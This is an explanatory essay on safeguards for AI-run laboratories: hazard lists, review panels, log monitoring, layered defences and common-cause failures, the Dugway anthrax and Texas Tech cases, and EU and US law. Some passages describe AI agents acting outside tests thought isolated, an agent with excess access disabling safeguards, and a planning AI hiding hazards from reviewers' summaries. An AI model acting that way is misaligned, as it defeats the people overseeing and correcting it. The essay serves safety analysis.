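A reviewer can stop a project without understanding it if the presence of a certain material is reason enough. Governments list dangerous organisms and toxins, and may require a permit to hold them whatever the purpose. Where such a rule applies, it is the best reply to the sceptics. If an AI agent orders a listed virus, the person who receives the order only has to find the virus on the list and ask for the permit, no matter how ingenious the agent's reason is or how much it knows about other fields.

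The lists have gaps, however. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that Singapore's export law covers synthetic DNA from listed organisms, but its law on domestic use lists only the natural pathogens. France has added synthetic DNA to its lists but has given suppliers no guidance on screening for it.

Someone also has to identify the material. US border agents can seize suspect biological samples but lack standard procedures for identifying them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Identification is easier in an autonomous laboratory that accepts only labelled materials from known suppliers.

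The most serious limit of a list is that it contains only what somebody thought to include. Gavi warns that screening for resemblance to known pathogens may work poorly on something genuinely new, so researchers are also trying to predict what a sequence would do. The screening software also needs constant maintenance. Researchers found a weakness in it in 2025, and the companies concerned issued fixes before the findings were published, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

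A list also wouldn't catch the four-step project if all its materials were ordinary. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, calls DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against an outbreak whatever its origin.

### Putting several fields on one panel

An organization can have a biologist, a chemist, an engineer and a safety officer together review the plan for a project that no list covers. None of them has to understand the whole plan. For example, the engineer could mention that it involves heating the ingredients, and the chemist could say whether that is dangerous.

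An expert panel works only if the right members talk to each other. A panel of five has ten pairs of experts whose fields might interact, and a panel of ten has 45. A larger panel knows more, but it needs longer discussions and may still miss the question that matters.

The workload is reasonable if the panel reviews whole plans. Five people who spend two hours on each project use ten working hours, so 100 projects a year would take 1,000 hours, or about half of one employee's time. But if an agent changed each project 20 times and the panel met for just as long over every change, the meetings would take another 20,000 hours, or about ten more employees. The panel would have to let the agent make most changes within limits set in advance and meet only for the important ones.

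A panel also sees only what people submit to it. That may be enough to prevent accidents in one laboratory, because the laboratory has the whole plan and wants the panel to find mistakes. The panel's review is less useful against deliberate misuse, because the person who submits the plan may leave something out. Records at a DNA company or a remote laboratory could reveal the omission, but a university's panel normally has no access to them.

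### Monitoring the whole sequence of actions

Logs can supply some of the information that people leave out. Homeland Security Newswire recommends recording an agent's original goal, its plan and every revision, the tools it uses, its requests for more access, and people's approvals and refusals. A supervisor or a program can then compare the work with the goal. If an agent assigned to improve one enzyme began to request unrelated materials, the change would stand out in the log even if each request was acceptable on its own.

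Most unusual research is harmless, so a monitor that looks for it will raise many false alarms. Suppose a monitor watches the 100,000 harmless projects and the one dangerous project from the earlier example. It has a 90% chance of flagging the dangerous one, and it wrongly flags 1% of the others. That makes 1,000 false alarms and, most likely, one real one. A full-time investigator who spent two hours on each alarm could check them all in about a year.

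One salary is a small price for preventing a catastrophe, but the investigator would look at about a thousand harmless projects for each dangerous one. People stop concentrating when nearly every alarm is false. The investigator might also reach the dangerous project months too late, unless the monitor ranked the alarms by urgency. False alarms also burden researchers, and Homeland Security Newswire warns that if a system treats ordinary biomedical research as suspicious, the work may move to places with less accountability.

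Confidentiality is a harder problem when the work involves several organisations. A drug company's orders could reveal what it is developing, so it won't want its suppliers to pool their records. The new US policy partly avoids this by having verified screeners report only flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. The authorities can then compare reports from different suppliers, while other orders stay private.

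In the four-step project, however, no single step would be flagged, so the authorities would have nothing to compare. Somebody would need records of ordinary orders to notice the combination, and nearly all of those orders would come from people who had done nothing wrong. Homeland Security Newswire suggests keeping such data for a limited time and restricting who can see it. But a short limit would make it harder to investigate an incident afterwards, which is one use for the records that American suppliers must keep for eight years.

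These objections are much weaker within one laboratory. The laboratory owns the records and knows which projects it has approved, so it can monitor the whole sequence without asking anyone else to share data.

### AI summaries for reviewers

An AI system could condense thousands of log entries into two pages and explain the chemistry to a biologist. In the study of customer checks that IFP cites, AI assistance was cheaper than human review and at least as accurate. But those checks deal with publications, affiliations and sanctions lists, which a reviewer can look up. A biologist who needs the summary because the chemistry is unfamiliar may have no way to confirm its claim that a mixture is stable.

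A summary from the system that wrote the plan may repeat its mistakes or leave out something it is hiding. A second AI model would provide some protection, but it may overlook the same hazard.

Reviewers can reduce this risk by using AI to find information instead of asking it for a verdict. The system could list every material with its purchase record, link each claim to an instrument reading, and mark which steps need a chemist. The chemist would then check those steps, so the biologist wouldn't have to rely on the AI's assessment of them. Marking a harmless step wastes a few minutes of the chemist's time, but if the system fails to mark a dangerous one, the biologist may assume the chemistry is safe and never call the chemist.

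Before relying on summaries, a laboratory could give reviewers practice plans with hidden hazards and compare those who have a summary with those who don't.

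## What would have to be missing for a catastrophe

Even a well-trained reviewer will sometimes approve a plan with a hidden hazard. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on the other safeguards in place. A laboratory accident becomes a catastrophe when it kills many people or spreads well beyond the building, and that normally takes several failures at once. Investigators often blame poor oversight after an accident, but the term is useful for prevention only if someone can check a laboratory for it.

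### A test for deficient oversight

Seven safeguards cover most of what people can do to keep a laboratory safe, and staff can test each of them without endangering anyone:

| Safeguard | What it should do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan review | A qualified person who didn't write the plan approves it before work starts | Hide a hazard in a practice plan and see whether the reviewer finds it |
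| Stock control | The laboratory knows how much dangerous material it holds and keeps to a limit | Count the stock and compare it with the record |
| Physical access limits | People and machines can reach only what the current plan needs | Request a harmless item that isn't in the plan |
| Interlocks | A device stops the operation at a set limit | Set the limit low and run the process with water |
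| Monitoring | Somebody notices a fault in time to act | Simulate a fault at night and time the response |
| Independent verification | A person or instrument that the AI system can't influence confirms its results | Slip in a sample that should fail |
| Authority to stop | The person on duty can halt the work without asking anyone | Hold an unannounced drill |

A safeguard is nominal if the laboratory has it on paper but it fails the test. Examples are a reviewer who approves plans without reading them and an interlock that staff have bypassed. Oversight of a hazard is deficient if any safeguard that the hazard calls for is absent or nominal.

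The definition depends on the hazard because no laboratory needs every safeguard against every danger. An interlock that cuts the power to an overheating vessel does nothing about a contaminated glove. Many ordinary laboratories would probably fail at least one of the tests, so a list of the tests a laboratory fails is more useful than an overall pass or fail.

Policies are easier to audit than working safeguards. In March 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed federal policies for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It checked them for six elements, including incident reporting, inventory control and inspections. Three of the eight departments and five of the 15 agencies had no policy. But a policy could contain all six elements even if the safeguards it describes did not work in practice.

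### Why one failure is rarely enough

Reason (2000) contrasts two ways of explaining an accident. The person approach blames individuals for being forgetful or inattentive. The system approach assumes that people will make mistakes and looks at their working conditions and the defences that should have caught the mistake.

Reason compares these defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, which open, close and move as equipment wears out and staff come and go. A fault usually passes through a hole in one slice and stops at the next. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

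Some holes in the safeguards appear at the moment of the accident, as when a technician silences an alarm without reading it. Others may have been there for years because of a decision that seemed harmless at the time. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 overfilled a plate, and the design got through because no template rule prohibited overfilling, a gap that would have remained even if someone had told the model to be more careful.

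An agent might propose a dangerous mixture and a reviewer might approve it, but toxic gas from the mixture would kill people outside the laboratory only if the laboratory had enough of the ingredients in stock, the interlock failed, the ventilation let the gas out, and somebody was close enough to breathe it. If any of these conditions were missing, the accident would be smaller or would not happen.

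Critics say the model oversimplifies how accidents happen. The US Chemical Safety Board used it to analyse a university explosion but noted that its diagram doesn't cover how large the holes are or how reliable each layer is. Anyone deciding which safeguard to pay for needs to know both.

### What each layer is worth

A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop a fault from becoming an accident by itself. Suppose that a laboratory has one dangerous fault a year and three layers against it. A person who responds to an alarm fails one time in 10. An interlock fails one time in 100, and so does a relief valve. If the layers fail independently, the expected number of accidents a year is:

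1 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The laboratory would have an accident once in 100,000 years on average. If it ran 100 times as many experiments and had 100 times as many faults, it would have one every 1,000 years. The next table shows what happens when layers are missing:

| Layers that work | Time between accidents, 1 fault a year | Time between accidents, 100 faults a year |
|---|---|---|
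| Person, interlock and relief valve | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Interlock and relief valve | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| Person and interlock | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| Person only | 10 years | 5 weeks |
| None | 1 year | 4 days |

A fast laboratory with all three layers is as safe as a slow one without a relief valve. The extra experiments multiply the risk by 100, and the laboratory's managers could cancel that out by adding one more independent layer that fails one time in 100. This is a fairly good answer to the worry that AI makes laboratories too fast to be safe, because each further layer of this kind would divide the risk by 100 again.

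The bottom rows are worrying. A slow laboratory that relies on one attentive person may go ten years without an accident, and its staff may conclude that the arrangement works. If the same laboratory then buys an AI system that runs 100 times as many experiments, it can expect an accident within weeks.

### When the layers share a weakness

The calculation so far assumes that the layers fail independently. But suppose that one computer sounds the alarm, runs the interlock and opens the relief valve. If that computer is out of action for about nine hours a year, a fault has about one chance in 1,000 of arriving while all three layers are down. This is a common-cause failure, and it changes the result a great deal:

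| | Independent layers | Layers with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fault a year | 100,000 years between accidents | About 1,000 years |
| 100 faults a year | 1,000 years | About 10 years |

At one fault a year, the shared weakness raises the risk of an accident as much as running 100 times as many experiments. In the fast laboratory, the two effects multiply, and the chance of an accident rises to about one in ten each year.

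The obvious improvements don't help much. These are the results for the fast laboratory:

| Change | Time between accidents |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 years |
| Make the interlock ten times as reliable | 10 years |
| Add a fourth layer that fails 1 time in 10 and depends on the same computer | 10 years |
| Run half as many experiments | 20 years |
| Make the computer's failures ten times rarer | 90 years |
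| Add a fourth layer that fails 1 time in 10 and doesn't depend on the computer | 100 years |

A mediocre safeguard that works independently of the others adds more protection here than an excellent one that shares their weakness. A manager who only counted safeguards would miss this difference, because either one would appear on a list as a fourth layer.

The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often one weakness disables several safeguards in an autonomous laboratory. In this example, all three layers would fail by chance one time in 100,000. A shared weakness rarer than that would add little to the risk, and the number of experiments would matter more. But that is a demanding standard for a single computer, password or manager.

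### Shared weaknesses in a laboratory run by AI

The safeguards in an autonomous laboratory can easily come to share a weakness, because software makes it convenient to run everything from one place. For example, an AI model might write the plan and summarize it for the reviewer, while a copy of the same model watches the cameras. If the model doesn't recognize that a mixture is unstable, it will write a dangerous plan and leave the danger out of the summary, and the copy will fail to flag the problem on camera.

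A single software account can control several safeguards. If one administrator's password allows changes to the approved materials, the temperature limits and the list of people who receive alarms, anyone who has the password can disable all three. An AI agent can also do this if it has more access than it needs, perhaps because somebody gave it the administrator's account to save time.

A second AI model from another company probably helps, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so both models may miss the same hazards. People's errors aren't fully independent of the software's either, since Anthropic's testers rarely caught the dangerous commands that its classifier had missed.

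Staff can look for shared weaknesses by checking each of the 21 pairs of the seven safeguards for a single failure that would disable both. The source of that failure might be a power supply, a network, an account, an AI model, a sensor or a person. For example, a manager who has promised results by Friday can weaken the plan review, the monitoring and the decision to stop, even if all the equipment works.

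Many of the remedies are cheap. A laboratory can give the agent its own account without permission to change limits, and install a separate thermometer that cuts the power without going through the main computer. Someone outside the project can hold the key to the chemical store. These measures don't require anyone to match the AI system's speed or understand all the information it has.

### The live anthrax shipments

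Many safeguards can fail because of one shared weakness, even when the work moves at human speed. On 22 May 2015, a private company reported that it had found live anthrax spores in a shipment from the US Army that should have contained only dead ones. The spores came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that supplied killed anthrax to laboratories working on defences against biological attack.

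The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found that samples from contaminated batches had reached 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries over 12 years. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) reports 575 shipments, or about one a week.

Dugway had safeguards. Staff irradiated the spores to kill them, tested each batch for survivors, and issued a "death certificate" when they found none. They certified all 86 batches made between 2004 and 2015. Staff could later retest only the 33 batches still in stock. Using a newer method, they found live spores in 17 of them.

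The test was weak partly because Dugway used only 5% of each sample for it, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, a news article on the Pentagon's first review. Suppose that the survivors spread evenly through a sample and that the test detects any it receives. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

where *n* is the number of live spores in the sample. With one survivor, the test would find it 5% of the time. With ten, it would find at least one 40% of the time, and it would take about 60 survivors to reach 95%. The Army investigators pointed out that only testing the whole batch could prove that nothing had survived, which would leave nothing to ship. A certificate could therefore honestly say that staff had found no live spores, but not that there were none.

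### How one certificate disabled the other safeguards

US rules require a laboratory that holds even one live anthrax spore to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but they exempt laboratories that hold only dead spores. Each recipient therefore took the certificate to mean that the material needed no registration, special containment or further testing. An error in the certificate removed all three safeguards at once.

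The company that discovered the problem tested its shipment only because the certificate was missing, according to BuzzFeed's report of a Pentagon briefing. If Dugway had included the certificate, the shipments might have continued.

Dugway had received earlier warnings. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), the record of a July 2015 hearing, a government lawyer described a shipment that Dugway had certified as dead in April 2007. Staff had ignored the result of Dugway's own test, which found live anthrax in the shipment. A CDC official added that many batches had failed the test and been irradiated again, which he said Dugway should have recognized as a sign that its method had too little margin of safety.

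Tim Murphy, who chaired the subcommittee that held the hearing, also quoted the Pentagon's admission that its laboratories "routinely operate outside validated experimental data" when killing spores. Nothing stopped them from working outside what would be called the operating envelope in an autonomous laboratory.

Outside inspectors didn't catch the problem at Dugway. According to the U.S. Army, they came every two to three years and announced their visits, so laboratories prepared carefully and tended to cut back dangerous work beforehand. The inspectors checked written procedures and cleanliness, but not how staff produced the killed spores. Dugway also failed to keep its video surveillance working or to investigate its mishaps, and some staff manipulated the documents supporting the certificates.

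Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the staff. The Pentagon's July review concluded that they appeared to have followed their protocols correctly but that the protocols were deficient, according to Defense One's *You’re Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015). Five months later, the Army's team, which had visited the site and gathered more evidence, described a "culture of complacency" going back to at least 2008, in which staff did not always follow the rules. But even the Army's team couldn't say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments, because scientists didn't know whether damaged spores could recover after passing the test.

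Nobody is known to have fallen ill, although 31 people took preventive treatment. The Army concluded that the shipments posed no risk to public health. The concentrations were low, and anthrax rarely passes from one person to another. Frank Pallone, a member of the House committee, warned that the next mistake might involve a highly infectious pathogen. The same lack of safeguards could have caused a catastrophe with such a pathogen.

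### Whether the lessons lasted

Other laboratories had the same problem as Dugway. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found 21 incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely. The federal program that regulates such laboratories had identified only ten of these incidents, because its reporting form had no category for this kind of failure. The program added the category in November 2017 and issued guidance on how to check that a method for killing pathogens works.

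The Pentagon moved more slowly. By March 2018, it had carried out 18 of the Army investigation's 35 recommendations and was working on the rest. GAO found that the Pentagon had no way to measure whether the changes were effective. Even when officials have marked a recommendation as complete, the safeguard it calls for may exist in name only.

### The explosion at Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye when an explosive compound detonated. The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* applied Reason's model and found holes in every layer of the university's safety management.

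The professors in charge had limited how much of such a compound students could make, but they told only some of the students and never wrote the limit down. None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit. The injured student and a less experienced colleague wanted one large batch for all their tests, so they made roughly 100 times the permitted amount. They had found that wetting small samples kept them from exploding, and assumed the same would be true of the larger batch.

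Nobody had to approve this decision. The university required advance approval for research on animals, human volunteers and some genetic work, but not for explosives. The investigators concluded that the arrangement depended on students knowing when to ask a professor. An autonomous laboratory has the same weakness if its agent has to stop only when it judges that it needs help, since an agent that doesn't recognize a hazard won't ask about it.

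The research group had had a warning about three years earlier, when another student confused two units of measurement and made far too much explosive. A professor noticed at a group meeting and immediately divided the material into smaller portions. The student who later lost his fingers was there, but nobody reported the incident outside the group or wrote a rule to prevent another. GPT-5 made a similar unit error in the Ginkgo project, and the error ruined a plate of harmless proteins.

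Inspectors often found violations in the chemistry laboratories, but the professors often didn't correct them. The safety office could advise a laboratory but had no power to close it. The office reported to the vice president for finance, who had no authority over research. Some professors felt that the inspectors were "building a case" against them, and said they couldn't "babysit" their students.

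A machine would have handled part of this better, because software can enforce a quantity limit more reliably than people can pass one on by word of mouth. If a robot had dispensed the ingredients, and the professors had set a limit in its controller that the students couldn't change, it would not have dispensed enough for the large batch.

### Which safeguards were missing, and for how long

The seven tests give similar results for the two sites, although one was a secure military laboratory and the other a university:

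| Safeguard | Dugway | Texas Tech |
|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Nominal: inspectors didn't examine the production method | Absent for explosives |
| Stock control | Nominal: in 2010, a packing slip described a regulated amount of a toxin as exempt | Nominal: students didn't know the limit, and nobody weighed the final batch |
| Physical access limits | Absent at many recipients, which believed the spores were dead | Absent: nothing stopped students from making a large batch |
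| Interlocks | Little use against this hazard | Investigators described none |
| Monitoring | Nominal: the site didn't keep its video surveillance working | Nominal: weekly meetings dealt mainly with results |
| Independent verification | Nominal: the division that made the batches also certified them | Nominal: inspectors' findings often led to no change |
| Authority to stop | Late: the CDC suspended Dugway's registration in August 2015 | Absent: the safety office couldn't close a laboratory |

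These gaps lasted for years. Dugway's test failed to detect live spores for more than a decade, and eight years passed between the 2007 warning and the discovery. Texas Tech wrote its chemical safety plan in 1997 without requiring a hazard check for explosives, so that gap had existed for 13 years. The chemistry department had not recorded attendance at safety training since 2002.

Neither failure had much to do with speed. Dugway sent about one bad shipment a week, which left plenty of time to check each one, and the Texas Tech students had been working on the compound for about a month. More time for review would not have helped, because nobody was using the available time to review effectively.

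This supports the view that missing safeguards can be a bigger problem than fast machines, but two cases are too few to establish it. Investigators find gaps in the laboratories that have had accidents, but many other laboratories probably had the same gaps and no accident. The Chemical Safety Board collected preliminary information on 120 incidents at American university laboratories between 2001 and 2011 and suggested that many of Texas Tech's problems were widespread.

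Speed would also have made both gaps more dangerous. At 100 times the pace, Dugway would have made its 575 shipments in about six weeks, leaving far less time for someone to discover the mistake by chance. But failed tests would also have accumulated faster, and counting them might have revealed the problem in the first week.

### AI agents outside their tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had acted outside tests the companies believed were isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in one of the incidents.

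Isolation can be a safeguard in name only, even when the AI company responsible for it believes it works. Using several agents from one developer doesn't necessarily add layers of protection, because they may all do the same wrong thing at once.

The incidents took place on computers and involved no laboratory materials. A laboratory can have barriers that no software command removes, such as a locked cupboard, a relief valve or an empty slot where a reagent would go. The incidents don't show how often these barriers fail. But they are a strong reason for a laboratory that uses network isolation as a safeguard to test that isolation as carefully as it would test an interlock.

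### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty of human oversight. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output, and halt it in a safe state. Another article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

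An autonomous laboratory that met all of this would pass several of the seven tests, but Article 14 will rarely apply to one. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. One route into that class is a list of sensitive uses. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education and migration as examples. Running experiments isn't on the list. The Act also exempts AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research. A company that used the same system to manufacture a product for sale would find it harder to claim the exemption.

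The other route applies when an AI system is a safety component in a machine or other regulated product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely closed this route for machinery in July 2026. Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, as the law firm Cooley explains. Some laboratory equipment could still qualify, for example if an AI system controlled the safety of a pressure vessel, but the duties for products don't begin until August 2028, a year later than lawmakers first planned.

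The Machinery Regulation takes over as the main set of rules for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the AI Act's requirements into the regulation. Machines may therefore go on sale for about 18 months before the detailed AI rules exist, although they must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements.

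The European Union excludes machinery that is "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A one-off robot that a research group built for its own experiment could fall under this exclusion. A robot arm that a manufacturer sells to hundreds of customers probably couldn't, even if some of them use it for research.

The regulation could also affect the files in Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, which specify how an AI agent may operate a device. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that a file limiting a robot arm's speed performs a safety function, so the file may be a regulated safety component. For some high-risk categories, an outside body would then have to assess it. But rules for machines mainly address the machine's own dangers, so a robot arm that fully complies can still pour the wrong chemical into a flask.

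### What American law requires

The federal process-safety rule requires companies to analyse hazards, write operating procedures, review changes before making them and investigate incidents. It would suit autonomous laboratories well, but it applies only to sites that hold large amounts of certain chemicals, and most research laboratories hold far less. If it did apply, a company would have to decide whether each new mixture counted as a change that needed review. Approving a range of mixtures in advance, as in staged approval, might be the only practical way to comply.

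The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a separate federal standard for laboratories in 1990. It deals mainly with chemicals that damage health through exposure. The Chemical Safety Board pointed out that it doesn't require laboratories to evaluate physical hazards such as explosions. Texas Tech modelled its safety plan on this standard, so the plan didn't require those evaluations either. The university didn't have to follow the standard, because federal OSHA rules don't cover employees of public universities in Texas.

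The strictest rules apply to select agents, the organisms and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. According to Pallone's summary at the 2015 hearing, laboratories must register, train their staff, secure the material and plan for incidents, and the FBI must assess anyone who will have access. Federal inspectors visit the laboratories, and violations can lead to fines or criminal charges.

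These duties apply whether a person or a machine does the work, so they are more useful here than the European rules. But the access restrictions were written for people. An FBI check can't assess an AI agent, and it seems unsettled whether someone who instructs a robot from another city needs the same clearance as someone who physically handles the material.

Dugway also showed how weak enforcement can be. By July 2015, the inspector general responsible for fines had imposed 20, totaling $2.4 million. Dugway had broken the rules in two cases but, according to testimony to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, received only letters because fining a federal laboratory would just move money between parts of the government.

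| Rules | What they reach | Main gap for autonomous laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Most laboratory work isn't on the list, and research systems are exempt |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines on sale from January 2027 | Chemical and biological hazards of the experiment |
| US process-safety rule | Sites with large amounts of certain chemicals | Most laboratories hold too little |
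| US laboratory standard | Chemical exposure in most private laboratories | Fires and explosions |
| US select-agent rules | Listed organisms and toxins | Unlisted material, and material that someone wrongly believes is dead |

None of these rules appears to require a laboratory to check whether several of its safeguards depend on the same AI model or software account. Research funders could ask for this check without a new law. After the Texas Tech explosion, the Department of Homeland Security, which funded the work, had outside experts review the safety procedures of every university in the program. The universities voluntarily stopped their explosives work until they had made changes, which took Texas Tech about four months and some of the others up to ten.
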